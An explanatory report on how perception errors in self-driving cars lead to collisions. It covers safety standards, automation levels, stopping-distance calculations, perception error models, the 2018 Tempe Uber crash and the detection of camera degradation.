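# Keeping perception errors in self-driving cars from becoming crashes: monitors, safety margins and fallbacks

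## What perception does in a self-driving car, and what it means to fail safely

A self-driving car can drive itself for part or all of a trip. Its automated driving system, made up of hardware and software, perceives the surroundings, plans a path and controls the steering, throttle and brakes. Far more cars have only driver assistance, which can steer and keep a distance from the car ahead while a human supervises throughout. Both kinds of system depend on perception, which turns sensor data into an estimate of what is around the car.

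Most perception software uses neural networks trained on labeled examples. These networks may fail to report a pedestrian who is there (a missed detection) or report one who is not (a ghost detection). Nobody has built a perception system free of such errors, so much of safety engineering concerns what the car does after one occurs. A design is "safe fail" if the system stays safe when part of it stops working as intended.

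### From the camera to the brakes

A car is driving west on a city street late in the afternoon. A pedestrian steps off the curb 40 meters ahead, with the low sun almost directly behind her.

Light reaches the camera's image sensor, a grid of elements that each turn brightness into a number. Every element has a ceiling. The sun drives the elements around the pedestrian to that ceiling, and light scattered inside the lens washes out much of the remaining picture, so the frame holds a white patch where her outline should be. Nothing in the camera has broken, and frames keep arriving on time and in the right format. (Glare of this sort figures in a US federal investigation of Tesla's driver assistance.)

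The detector is a neural network that takes each frame and returns a list of boxes, each with a class, such as "pedestrian" or "car", and a confidence score between 0 and 1. The software then drops every box that scores below some threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.5, and the network gives a pedestrian 0.9 on an overcast day but 0.2 in glare. In glare, the software would drop her box. A threshold of 0.1 would keep it, but would probably also let through many false detections, and a car that brakes hard for those endangers whoever is driving behind it.

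Next, a tracker links detections from frame to frame and estimates each object's position and speed. Trackers can bridge a gap of a few frames, but if glare hid the pedestrian from the start, there is no track to extend. Prediction then forecasts where the tracked objects will be over the next few seconds, planning computes a path and speed that avoid those forecast positions, and control converts the plan into steering angle and brake pressure. Because the pedestrian is missing from the tracked objects, the planner computes a path as if the road were clear and the car does not brake, even though every stage after the detector has worked correctly on the wrong input it received.

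Many cars have other sensors to fall back on. Varshney and Alemzadeh (2016), in *On the Safety of Machine Learning*, describe cars that combine laser range finders and radar with video and satellite positioning to build a three-dimensional map of the surroundings. A laser range finder, or lidar, supplies its own light, so it may well detect the pedestrian despite the sun. Whether that helps her depends on how the software combines the sensor data when the lidar detects her and the camera does not. The effect of a missed detection also depends on what the car plans to do. If she had been walking away along the far sidewalk, missing her would have made no difference.

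### Why a learned detector is not ordinary software

For conventional brake software, an engineer can write a requirement such as "when the pedal passes a given position, reach a given pressure within a set number of milliseconds." Programmers implement the requirement and testers check the code against it. Nobody can write an equivalent requirement for detecting pedestrians, because it would have to describe, in terms of pixels, cases such as a child in a costume, a man half hidden by a van and a woman against the sun. Engineers instead give the software examples to learn from.

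In *Practical Solutions for Machine Learning Safety in Autonomous Vehicles*, Mohseni, Pitale and colleagues (2020) put this missing specification first among the gaps between machine learning and automotive safety practice, and called the design specification of learned models generally inadequate. A network learns what a pedestrian is from training data, and what it learns may differ from what its designers intended. In a later survey, *Taxonomy of Machine Learning Safety*, Mohseni, Yu and colleagues (2021) called a formal design specification generally infeasible. Engineers can partly make up for this by specifying the training data and what it must cover, or by splitting one large network into smaller ones with narrower tasks.

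The training procedure itself adds to the trouble. In the standard recipe, engineers search for the model h that makes the average penalty over m training examples as small as possible:

R_emp(h) = (1/m) · Σ L(h(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here xᵢ is an image, yᵢ its correct label, and L a penalty for the difference between the model's output and that label. *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning* (Varshney, 2016) lists what this average leaves out. The training images may come from a different distribution than the images the car will meet. Even if the distribution is right, the training set may contain no images of some rare situations, and the model's output there depends on the assumptions its design uses to fill gaps. L is also an abstract measure of error, so unless someone builds harm into it, it may penalize missing a pedestrian in the lane no more than missing one behind a fence. Finally, a low average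 over very many images doesn't guarantee that the model will detect the pedestrian in the glare during the few seconds of video in which she appears.

A model's confidence score often fails to show that an input is unlike its training data. A classifier divides the space of possible inputs into regions, and its score usually drops near the boundary between two of them. This makes sense where training examples are plentiful, because the boundary runs through the ambiguous cases. But Varshney points out that where there are no examples, the boundary's position is close to arbitrary, so distance from it means little. Mohseni and colleagues cite a stronger result for networks built from ReLUs, a very common type of unit: their confidence can become arbitrarily high as inputs move further from the training data. Glare can therefore pull a pedestrian's score below the threshold or produce a high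 score for "empty road". The second error is worse because the high score gives later stages no sign that anything is wrong.

Conventional methods for assuring software quality work poorly for such a component. Its behavior depends on millions of numerical weights, so inspectors cannot trace a requirement to particular lines of code. They also cannot verify the component on every possible camera image. Mohseni and colleagues cite a 2017 analysis by Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki, which found that about 40 percent of the software methods in the main automotive safety standard do not apply to machine learning.

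### Two standards for two kinds of failure

ISO 26262, from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), is a standard for functional safety, the absence of unreasonable risk from malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems. Engineers who follow it analyze hazards at the level of the whole vehicle, derive safety goals from them, and turn those goals into requirements for hardware and software, with tests at each level. It covers both random hardware failures and systematic ones such as programming errors. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 3* (2018) expressly excludes the nominal performance of these systems, meaning how well they work when nothing has malfunctioned.

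ISO 26262 does not cover the case of the pedestrian in the glare, because the camera, the network and the brakes all worked as designed. It would have applied if a voltage spike had disabled the camera.

For such cases ISO (2022) published a second standard, ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality*. It covers hazards from "functional insufficiencies", which are incomplete specifications or technical limits of components. An insufficiency can have no effect for years until the car meets a "triggering condition", a specific circumstance on the road that activates it. ISO's own example is an emergency braking system that mistakes a road sign for a car ahead and brakes on the highway. In the street scene, the triggering condition is the low sun. The insufficiency is the camera's narrow brightness range, the detector's weakness on washed-out images, or both. The hazardous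 behavior that results is holding speed.

ISO also distinguishes insufficiencies that lead to hazardous behavior alone from those that do so only in combination. If the lidar normally detects pedestrians that the camera misses, a camera miss leads to harm only when the lidar channel has a weakness too. The driver can also be a layer of protection. In ISO's example of a highway assistant that steers under human supervision, harm occurs only if the system follows a wrong path while the driver is not paying attention and the camera monitoring the driver fails to detect the inattention.

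The boundary between ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 is not sharp. ISO concedes that a weak detector could be regarded as a systematic fault, which would put it back under ISO 26262. ISO 21448 is a separate standard because ISO 26262 assumes that the intended function is safe and addresses departures from it, whereas the safety of a learned perception function is itself in doubt. Under ISO 21448, developers look for hazardous scenarios, known and unknown, then improve or restrict the function until they can argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. Mohseni and colleagues observe that the standard treats the learned model as a black box and recommends improving its performance, but this is difficult to do.

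### Four strategies from older engineering

Engineers in other fields have long worked with imperfect parts. In 2008 Möller and Hansson sorted these fields' safety measures into four groups, and Varshney applied the same groups to machine learning.

Inherently safe design removes the hazard, as when an airship is filled with a gas that doesn't burn instead of hydrogen. Varshney's equivalent for machine learning is a model that is simple enough for people to read and uses only features that cause the outcome. Engineers can then find and delete accidental patterns before the model is used.

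Safety reserves leave room for a hazard that remains in the system. In mechanics, a safety factor is the ratio between the largest load a structure can bear and the load its designers planned for, and a safety margin is the difference between the two. Varshney applies this idea to machine learning by choosing a model based on its worst case. Let θ stand for what the engineers do not know about operating conditions, R(h, θ) for the risk of model h under those conditions, and R*(θ) for the risk of the best model they could have picked had they known θ. The engineers choose h to keep the largest value of R(h, θ) − R*(θ) across possible values of θ small.

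A safe-fail part leaves the system safe when it fails, like a fuse or a dead man's switch on a train. The textbook version for a learned model is the reject option, in which the model returns no answer when it cannot give a reliable one, and a person reviews the case. This suits loan applications but not cars. Varshney and Alemzadeh note that at the scale of milliseconds, only a mechanism like the dead man's switch, which brings operations to a stop in a reasonable manner, is fast enough. The reject option also relies on the model's confidence scores, so it does not catch answers that are wrong but confident.

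Procedural safeguards are the measures outside the core function, such as training, audits and posted warnings.

Mohseni and colleagues applied this scheme to cars. They judged inherently safe perception to be far off and concentrated on safe fail and safety margins. For safe fail, they proposed run-time monitors, which check, while the car is driving, whether another component can be trusted. A monitor may estimate the model's uncertainty, predict its errors on familiar kinds of input, or flag out-of-distribution inputs, meaning sensor data unlike the model's training data. When it raises an alarm, the system degrades in a planned way, for instance by warning the driver to take over. For safety margins, they proposed training methods that make a model more robust to new surroundings and to images corrupted by snow, fog or electrical interference. They discussed procedural safeguards more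 briefly, mostly displays that would show drivers the system's confidence in its detections.

They use "safety margin" to mean the difference between a model's performance on its training data and its performance on the open road. A detector that finds 98 percent of pedestrians in training and 93 percent in traffic has a gap of five percentage points, which engineers want to shrink. From here on, this report uses the term in a sense close to the mechanical one, in which a bigger margin is better. It means distance, time or speed held in reserve so that an error within a stated size causes no collision. A car that could stop eight meters short of a pedestrian has a margin of eight meters, however well or badly its detector generalizes.

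### Who takes over when the system cannot go on

Warning the driver requires a driver, and many automated cars have none. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), also known as J3016, provides the usual terms for these arrangements. It starts from the operational design domain (ODD), the conditions engineers designed a system for, such as road types, weather, speeds and times of day. One of its examples is a vehicle confined to a military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 miles per hour.

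The fallback is what happens when normal operation cannot continue. A person performing it may simply drive on by hand. An automated driving system performing it must bring the car to a minimal risk condition, a stable, stopped state such as standing on the shoulder with the hazard lights on. The levels of automation differ chiefly in who does what:

| Level | Name | Who watches the road and responds | Who performs the fallback |
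|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No driving automation | Driver | Driver |
| 1 | Driver assistance | Driver | Driver |
| 2 | Partial driving automation | Driver | Driver |
| 3 | Conditional driving automation | System | A user who must be ready to take over |
| 4 | High driving automation | System | System |
| 5 | Full driving automation | System | System |

At Level 1 the system either steers or controls speed, and at Level 2 it does both. SAE International uses "driver assistance" only for Level 1, but here the term covers both levels because a human has to supervise in either case. Levels 3 to 5 are automated driving systems. A Level 5 system has no ODD limits, so it must be able to drive wherever a typically skilled driver could.

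When glare blinds the car's perception, the automation level determines who must respond. At Level 2, the driver has to notice the pedestrian and brake, whether or not any warning sounds. At Level 3, the user may look away from the road, so the system has to detect the problem, issue a request to intervene and keep driving for at least several seconds while the user gets ready. It still relies on the blinded perception during those seconds. At Level 4, nobody in the car has any duty to respond, so the system must reach the minimal risk condition with whatever sensing it has left.

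An automation level describes what the manufacturer designed the system to do and doesn't measure how well it performs. A Level 3 user who has fallen asleep is still the fallback by definition, and a Level 4 prototype is still Level 4 when a test driver is at the wheel.

SAE International and ISO differ slightly on what triggers a fallback. For SAE, the trigger is either a system failure, which it defines as a malfunction, or an exit from the ODD. Glare on a working camera is not clearly either one. Some changes in conditions are also too brief to count as an exit. A system may keep driving through a short stretch of faded lane markings and hand over only when a longer one follows, and it faces the same choice when a low sun comes and goes between buildings. ISO adds a third trigger, the detection of a functional insufficiency, and gives a sensor blocked by ice as an example of what might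 call for a response. This wording fits learned perception better, but it also makes the fallback depend on detection, so an insufficiency that no monitor detects will not trigger one.

A car can reach a minimal risk condition without stopping in a good place. SAE International allows it to stop in its current path or move out of traffic first, depending on what has failed and where. SAE uses a separate term, failure mitigation strategy, for cases where the automated driving system itself is disabled, such as by a complete loss of power, or where a Level 3 user never responds to the request to take over. The vehicle then brings itself to a controlled stop wherever it is, which may be in a live traffic lane.

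## How a missed or late detection becomes a collision

Suppose a car is traveling at 50 km/h, or 13.9 meters per second, toward a pedestrian standing 25 meters ahead. Once the detector reports her, the system needs 0.5 seconds to plan a stop and build up brake pressure, during which the car covers 6.9 meters. Braking at a = 7 m/s² then takes another v²/(2a), or 13.8 meters. The car stops after 20.7 meters, about 4 meters short of her.

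If the detector takes a further 0.6 seconds to report her, the car travels another 8.3 meters at full speed. It then has 9.7 meters left but needs 13.8 to stop, so it hits her at about 27 km/h. The spare 4.3 meters allowed for a delay of only 0.31 seconds, about half the actual delay.

| Extra delay | Outcome |
|---|---|
| None | Stops 4.3 m short |
| 0.3 s | Stops 0.1 m short |
| 0.4 s | Hits her at 15 km/h |
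| 0.6 s | Hits her at 27 km/h |
| 1.0 s | Hits her at 42 km/h |
| 1.3 s | Hits her at 50 km/h, before the brakes act |

A car braking at a constant rate loses much of its speed in the last few meters, so impact speed rises steeply just past the limit. Many perception errors cause harm by delaying braking by tenths of a second, and the length of the delay depends on the later stages of the system.

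### What each type of error does to the later stages

*A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (Hoss, Scholtes and Eckstein, 2021) distinguishes errors about whether an object exists, about its state (position, size, speed) and about its class. Missed and ghost detections are existence errors. A late detection is a run of misses that starts when the object first appears.

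A tracker bridges a short gap in detections by moving the object's estimated position forward at its last known speed until the next detection. It must eventually drop an undetected object, or the car would keep braking for things that are no longer there. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) analyzes a car approaching a stopped vehicle. Eight consecutive misses have almost no effect. After the ninth, the tracker drops the vehicle, so the planner has no object to avoid and may even speed up the car. Five more misses, fourteen in total, lead to a crash.

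The tracker can't help with a late detection, as the glare example showed. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) reports two road tests in which a person partly hid a stop sign. At 10 mph, confidence in the sign started high and then fell sharply. At 25 mph, the perception outputs agreed that there was no sign, so agreement between outputs doesn't guarantee that they are right. Two drives are limited evidence, but the study's simulations had shown the same patterns.

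Trackers usually filter out ghosts by requiring a detection to persist for several frames before the car acts on it, which also delays the response to real objects. At ten frames per second, waiting for a third frame adds 0.2 seconds, which would use up 2.8 of the 4.3 spare meters in front of the pedestrian.

A misplaced detection can cause anything from a rough stop to a collision. If the planner places a pedestrian at 30 meters instead of 25, it calculates that the car must brake at 4.2 m/s² when it actually needs 5.3. If the estimate improves as the car gets closer, the planner brakes harder later and the stop is rough. A sideways error can be worse, since it may place the pedestrian in the next lane, so that the planner doesn't brake at all. Position errors also cause speed errors. If an object's reported position jumps by 0.3 meters between frames a tenth of a second apart, it appears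 to move at 3 m/s, and a two-second forecast based on that speed would be 6 meters off. Trackers smooth out much of this jitter, but the smoothing makes them respond more slowly when an object does change course.

Misclassifying an obstacle is often harmless. Piazzoni, Cherian and colleagues (2023) point out in *PEM* that the label doesn't matter as long as the car stops for the obstacle or steers around it. A wrong label can cause problems when the system uses it to predict movement, because a vehicle will probably follow its lane while a pedestrian may walk straight across it.

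### A lead car that vanishes

*Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (Ganiuly, Bolatbek and Smaiyl, 2025) measured several of these effects in simulation. The simulated car had a lidar detector, a simple tracker and two rule-based controllers. Automatic emergency braking acted when the time to collision (the distance to the obstacle divided by the closing speed) fell below 1.2 seconds, and adaptive cruise control kept at least 1.8 seconds behind the car ahead. The study ran six driving scenarios 120 times each with normal perception, then repeated them with errors of controlled size and duration in the list of detected objects. The controllers' only inputs were that list and the car's own motion.

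The worst results came from missed detections. When the lead vehicle on a highway disappeared from perception for more than 0.4 seconds, 27.3 percent of runs ended in a collision, compared with none under normal perception. Braking began 0.6 seconds late on average, and the minimum time to collision fell from 1.9 to 0.7 seconds. These collisions happened after the lead vehicle had reappeared. The controller treated it as a new object and restarted its hazard estimate, so the delay continued after perception had recovered. In stop-and-go traffic, collisions were rarer, but the car came within a meter of an obstacle in 34.6 percent of runs, up from 2.3 percent with normal perception.

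A ghost car, meaning one the system detected but that wasn't there, set off emergency braking in 41.8 percent of highway runs. In most of these cases the ghost car lasted less than 0.3 seconds. Overestimating distances by 20 percent delayed braking by half a second on average. When detections flickered from frame to frame, the car alternately braked and accelerated in about half the runs, although each error was small.

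Two simple countermeasures reduced the effects of detection errors. Requiring a detection to persist for three frames cut false emergency braking by 63.7 percent. Slowing down whenever detections became unstable reduced highway collisions from 27.3 to 9.4 percent of runs but increased average travel time by 6.8 percent.

Some of the published figures are inconsistent. Emergency braking occurred in 6.1 percent of the normal runs, yet the lowest time to collision in any of them was 1.6 seconds, above the 1.2-second trigger. The study also reports a peak emergency deceleration of no more than 6.0 m/s² in normal runs, but compares the ghost results with a baseline in which 4.8 percent of events exceeded 6.5 m/s². The restart after a gap is a plausible weakness in real systems, but the controllers were deliberately simple, so the 27.3 percent figure applies only to this setup and doesn't show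 how often production cars would crash.

### Why the length of a gap matters more than the miss rate

Suppose two detectors each miss a pedestrian in 10 percent of frames, at ten frames per second. Detector A's misses are independent from frame to frame, so once a gap begins, the probability that it lasts at least six frames (the 0.6 seconds in the stopping example) is 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000. In detector B, a miss is followed by another miss with probability 0.9, and a detection is followed by a miss with probability 0.011. Its miss rate is also 10 percent, but 59 percent of its gaps last six frames or more. If a pedestrian stayed in view the whole time, A would miss her for at least 0.6 seconds about once every 31 hours, and B about once every 17 seconds.

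When a real detector misses an object in one frame, it will probably miss it in the next, because the cause is likely to still be present. Two frames a tenth of a second apart are nearly identical. The sun is in the same place, a van hides the same half of a pedestrian, and the network's weights haven't changed. Piazzoni and colleagues list distance, position relative to the sensors, occlusion and surface material among the influences on perception errors, and most of these change little between frames. Tracking filters also carry errors forward, because their output depends on their previous state.

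Published miss rates don't show this difference, because detectors A and B would have the same rate. UL 4600 is a voluntary safety standard for autonomous products. Under the version that Hoss and colleagues reviewed, manufacturers should support their claims about perception with at least the rates of missed and ghost detections.

It is less clear how much more dangerous long gaps are than sporadic misses. Piazzoni and colleagues wrote that long gaps may raise slightly greater safety concerns. Ganiuly and colleagues went further and concluded that the persistence of errors over time affected their controllers more than spatial inaccuracy did. The stopping example suggests that both could be right, depending on the margin, because a car with two seconds to spare can tolerate gaps that would make a car with 0.3 seconds crash.

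*The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) ties perception errors to what the car is doing when they occur. It defines a "hazardous misperception pattern" as a driving scenario in which some wrong move would end in a crash, paired with the set of error sequences that would cause that move. In the paper's example, a car is waiting to turn left while another approaches. If perception misses the oncoming car or misjudges its speed over enough frames, the automated driving system turns into its path. The same sequence of errors would do no harm while the car was waiting at a red light. Engineers can work out by analysis and experiment which sequences are long enough to cause the dangerous turn.

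### Perception error models

To find out how a planner copes with such sequences, developers mostly use simulation. Simulating raw camera images and laser returns takes a lot of computing power, and the results still differ from real sensor data. A perception error model leaves the sensors out. It takes the simulator's true list of objects and corrupts it in the way a real perception system would. *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) proposed putting such a model in place of the whole sensing and perception stage, and Piazzoni and colleagues later fitted one to recorded data. In their notation:

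PEM(W) ≈ W + E

R = DP(W + E)

W is the true list of surrounding objects, E the perception error, DP the driving policy (the planner), and R the car's response.

They replayed 1,000 scenes of 20 seconds each from nuScenes, a public dataset recorded in Boston and Singapore, through the perception software of Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving system, and compared its output with the dataset's labels. They divided the car's surroundings into cells 10 meters deep and 30 degrees wide, with four levels of visibility for each. Each combination of cell and visibility level got its own Markov chain, a random process in which the next state depends only on the current one. The two states are "detected" and "undetected", and the probability of staying undetected sets the typical length of a gap, as it did for detector B. Each combination also got a bell-shaped distribution of errors in distance and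 angle.

Piazzoni and colleagues then ran Apollo in a simulator 500 times for each combination of three scenarios and three sensor setups. They treated coming within 1 meter of an obstacle as seriously as a collision. The car never came that close with lidar alone, or with lidar, camera and radar together. With only the front camera, it did so in 99.2 percent of runs when a pedestrian walked out in front of it, and in 61.6 percent of runs behind a slower car. The camera-only setup detected the pedestrian about as often as the others did, but located her so inaccurately that the planner did not recognize the coming collision. Comparing detection rates would not have revealed this error.

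A chain fitted to the nuScenes labels cannot represent gaps much shorter than half a second, because the labels come only twice a second. The 0.31 seconds that separated a stop from a crash in the stopping example is therefore too short for the model to capture. Piazzoni and colleagues also acknowledge that properly validating a model tuned on real data would require physical tests.

Error models can support proofs as well as simulations. *Control Analysis and Design for Autonomous Vehicles Subject to Imperfect AI-Based Perception* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) combines random switching between detected and undetected states with measurement noise, and applies the result to adaptive cruise control. It derives conditions under which the expected squared deviation from the desired distance and speed stays below a fixed bound. Because the bound applies to an average, a rare long gap in detection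 could still end in a crash. Calculating accident probabilities requires a further step, which *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) takes for intersections.

### What average detection scores hide

Developers usually compare detectors by benchmark scores such as mean average precision, which combines the share of reported objects that are real with the share of real objects the detector finds. Such a score can count a harmless miss as heavily as a deadly one. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which missing a parked car 50 meters away in the next lane lowers a detector's score as much as missing a car 10 meters straight ahead on a collision course.

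They propose scoring each error by the effort needed to avoid a collision. For a missed object, they calculate in every frame how hard the car would have to brake if it began to react at that moment, and keep the highest value. They call this the maximum deceleration rate. For an object at constant speed, the braking needed is

a = Δv² / (2(R − Δv·t))

where Δv is the closing speed, R the distance and t the reaction time, which they set at 0.3 seconds. For the pedestrian 25 meters ahead of a car doing 50 km/h, this gives 4.6 m/s². After 0.6 seconds of misses she is 16.7 meters away and the figure is 7.7, past the 6 m/s² at which their scale rates an error "imminent". The score captures what the miss rate leaves out, namely how close the car got during the gap.

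Ghosts are scored with a different metric, false speed reduction, which is the average braking a ghost would require multiplied by how long it lasts. One tracker reported a nonexistent object 20 to 25 meters ahead for 19 seconds. The required braking was never more than gentle, but it added up to 7.2 m/s, or 26 km/h, of lost speed. A third metric measures the sideways acceleration needed to steer clear. One missed car directly ahead received the maximum braking score of 10 m/s², although a gentle lane change would have avoided it.

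Kaul and colleagues tested three perception systems on nuScenes and on a second dataset, Argoverse 2. Between 65 and 93 percent of errors fell below the study's thresholds for a critical error. Ranking the systems by the new scores sometimes reversed their order by error count. On nuScenes, a system called CenterPoint produced more ghost cars than one called AB3DMOT (40,172 against 36,239), but its ghost cars required a third less braking in total. BEVFusion, which combines lidar and camera, had by far the fewest ghost cars but the most critical misses of real cars, 919 against 696 for AB3DMOT. The same confidence score can mean different things in different detectors, so using one confidence threshold for all three may explain part of this result.

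The absolute numbers of critical and imminent misses depend heavily on which objects count as being on a possible collision course. The main check does not account for lanes, and roughly 90 percent of the missed cars it rated critical on nuScenes were off the self-driving car's path. A stricter check reduced the total across the three systems from 2,946 to 47.

The ghost score can exceed any speed a car could actually lose. Its highest value was 200 m/s, because the recorded car never braked for the ghost and the required braking kept adding up. The score also gives more weight to how long the braking lasts than to how hard it is. A ghost that requires braking at 6.5 m/s² for 0.3 seconds scores about 2 m/s, which is only "moderate", but ghosts that brief caused most of the false emergency braking in the simulation by Ganiuly and colleagues. Kaul and colleagues recommend their metrics for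 choosing which recorded errors to examine more closely, not as proof of safety. A moving car couldn't calculate them anyway, since they require labels showing what was really there.

### The Tempe crash

A car can also hit a person its detector has reported for several seconds. On the evening of March 18, 2018, in Tempe, Arizona, a test vehicle killed a 49-year-old woman whom its system had first detected 5.6 seconds before impact. The vehicle was a Volvo SUV that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted with its own automated driving system, and a human operator sat behind the wheel to supervise. The woman was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), reconstructs the last seconds from the system's data. The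 system reported no sensor or system failure during the trip.

Uber's software predicted an object's path from its class and its earlier positions. The class determined the object's goal, so a vehicle in a traffic lane would normally have the goal of following that lane. Objects classed as "other" had no goal, and the software treated them as stationary. Whenever an object's class changed, the software stopped using its earlier positions.

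| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (radar) | None |
| 5.2 | Other (lidar) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left of the SUV |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
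| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the SUV's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the SUV's lane |

The woman was walking toward the SUV's lane all this time. Her successive positions would have shown this, but each time the software changed her classification, it treated her as a new object with no history. A steady "pedestrian" label would have helped, but less than one might expect, because the software didn't assign a goal to pedestrians away from crosswalks either. It could predict that they would cross only from their observed speed, and only while the label stayed the same.

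At 1.5 seconds before impact, the system planned to steer around the pedestrian to the right. By 1.2 seconds that was no longer possible, and avoiding her would have required braking harder than 7 m/s², which Uber had defined as an emergency. The system then suppressed its own braking for one second, or until the operator took over, while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. It did not alert the operator when this pause began. Uber had added the pause because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason, but in this case it delayed the response to a real hazard.

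After that second, the design allowed maximum braking only if braking could still prevent the collision. It couldn't, so 0.2 seconds before impact the system sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The SUV was traveling at 39 mph (63 km/h) just before it hit her. It had slowed by a few miles per hour since first detecting her, mainly because it was due to turn right at the next intersection.

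About 22 meters remained when the suppression began. Braking at 7 m/s² from that moment would have cut the impact speed to under 20 mph if the brakes had reached full force immediately. Uber's limits also prevented this, because they allowed deceleration to increase by no more than 5 m/s² each second, so reaching 7 m/s² would have taken 1.4 seconds.

The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road. Her phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip, and she looked down for about five of the last six seconds before the crash. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak oversight of operators among the contributing factors.

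Uber had also disabled Volvo's collision warning and emergency braking whenever its own system was driving, partly because the two sets of radars used the same frequencies. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement with its emergency braking switched on, assuming ideal sensors. The simulated car avoided her in 17 and slowed to less than 10 mph before impact in the other three.

After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's history when its class changes and to allow for pedestrians crossing anywhere. It also removed the one-second suppression and let the car brake hard even when that could only soften a collision. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber ran the sensor data from the crash through a newer version of the software and reported that this version classified the woman correctly at about 88 meters and began braking more than four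 seconds before the original time of impact. These are Uber's own results, and because the newer version included other changes, they don't show how much of the improvement came from keeping the tracking history.

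## Camera degradation and how a car detects it

In the Tempe crash, the sensors registered the pedestrian but the software mishandled the data. Glare, fog and dirt cause an earlier failure by obscuring a pedestrian in the camera image, so the software can't detect the person. The car can still recognize that its images have become poor, which is called degradation detection, and then slow down or warn its driver. The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), has been investigating since October 2024 whether Tesla's degradation detection works.

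### What an image loses

A detector can pick out a pedestrian only if she looks different from the background. Contrast is the difference in brightness between the two, divided by the brightness of the background.

Glare, as in the street scene at the start, saturates part of the image sensor. Every saturated element returns the same number, so no processing can recover the differences there. Many cameras combine a short exposure with a long one to widen their range, but the sun can saturate even the short one. Glare also spreads stray light over the rest of the frame, which lowers contrast. If the background measures 80 units and a pedestrian's coat 40, the contrast is 50 percent. If stray light adds 400 units to both, they measure 480 and 440, and the contrast falls to 8 percent. The difference is still 40 units, but it's now easy to lose in noise or rounding.

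Fog also adds scattered light, and it weakens the light coming from the object. The standard formula for uniform fog in daylight is

C(d) = C₀ · e^(−βd)

where C₀ is the contrast up close, d the distance and β the density of the fog. Meteorologists commonly define visibility V as the distance at which 5 percent of the contrast remains, which makes β about 3/V. In fog with a visibility of 100 meters, a pedestrian keeps 47 percent of her contrast at 25 meters and 22 percent at 50. A detector can therefore work well on nearby objects and still miss the ones the car needs to start braking for. Lenor (2016), in *Model-Based Estimation of Meteorological Visibility in the Context of Automotive Camera Systems*, treated the problem of estimating V from a car's own camera.

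Airborne dust behaves much like fog, except that a car can drive from clear air into a thick cloud within a second. Rain adds streaks, and drops on the glass act as small lenses that distort the scene behind them. Communications of the ACM's *Clearing Up the Picture* also mentions dulled colors and distant objects that disappear.

Camera images are noisy in the dark because the sensor collects too little light. Photons arrive at random, so a count of N photons fluctuates by about √N, which is 1 percent for a pixel that collects 10,000 photons and 10 percent for one that collects 100. A longer exposure collects more light, but a car at 50 km/h moves 42 centimeters in 30 milliseconds, which blurs nearby objects. *PanopticVis* (Sakaino, 2023) points out that headlights, street lamps and raindrops on the lens make night images worse. Dirt on the lens is too close to be in focus, so even a small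 speck blurs a wide patch of the image.

Radar and lidar have different weaknesses, mostly because of their wavelengths. Lidar uses near-infrared light, which fog droplets scatter about as strongly as they scatter visible light. Each pulse has to cross the fog twice, so in the fog described above, about 5 percent of the pulse remains after the round trip to an object 50 meters away. Automotive radar has a wavelength of about 4 millimeters, hundreds of times the size of a typical fog droplet, so its waves pass through fog with little loss.

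| Condition | Camera | Lidar | Radar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low sun | Saturation and stray light | Somewhat shorter range | No real effect |
| Fog or dust | Contrast falls with distance | Weak returns and stray points | Little effect |
| Heavy rain | Streaks, blur, drops on the glass | Weak returns and stray points | Some loss and clutter |
| Darkness | Noise and motion blur | No real effect | No real effect |
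| Dirt or ice on the sensor | Blurred or blocked patch | Blocked patch | Little effect from thin dirt, more from ice or wet snow |

### From a poor image to an alarm

The simplest checks for camera degradation use the image itself. Software can count saturated pixels, measure how sharp the edges are, or look for a patch that stays the same while the car moves, which suggests dirt. These checks take little computation, but each can raise false alarms. A white truck close ahead can saturate much of the frame, and an empty road at night has few edges in any weather. The patent *Visibility Condition Determinations for Autonomous Driving Operations* describes an equally simple approach, in which the vehicle compares a reading from a light sensor or camera with a threshold and adjusts its driving settings accordingly.

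Newer methods use a neural network trained to recognize degradation. ClearSightNet, a network from NVIDIA, marks two kinds of region in each image. "Occlusion" covers regions blocked by dirt or snow and regions saturated by the sun, since neither contains usable information. "Reduced visibility" covers regions dimmed by rain, glare or fog, where later stages can still use the detections but should give them less weight.

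Tesla has patented a finer version, described in *Fail-safe corrective actions based on vision information for autonomous vehicles* (Balakrishnan, Hunter and colleagues, 2026). It divides each camera image into rectangles, and a network rates how much visibility each one has lost. The grid helps because lost visibility matters less in the sky than on the road. The network can also tag the scene with a condition such as haze, rain, smoke or fog. The car then reduces its speed, brakes, or temporarily switches off automated driving so that a person can take over, and it may show the reason on its display. Tesla applied for the patent in May 2023. Tesletter's *Issue 411* presents the method as something Tesla's cars now use, but the patent doesn't establish that they do.

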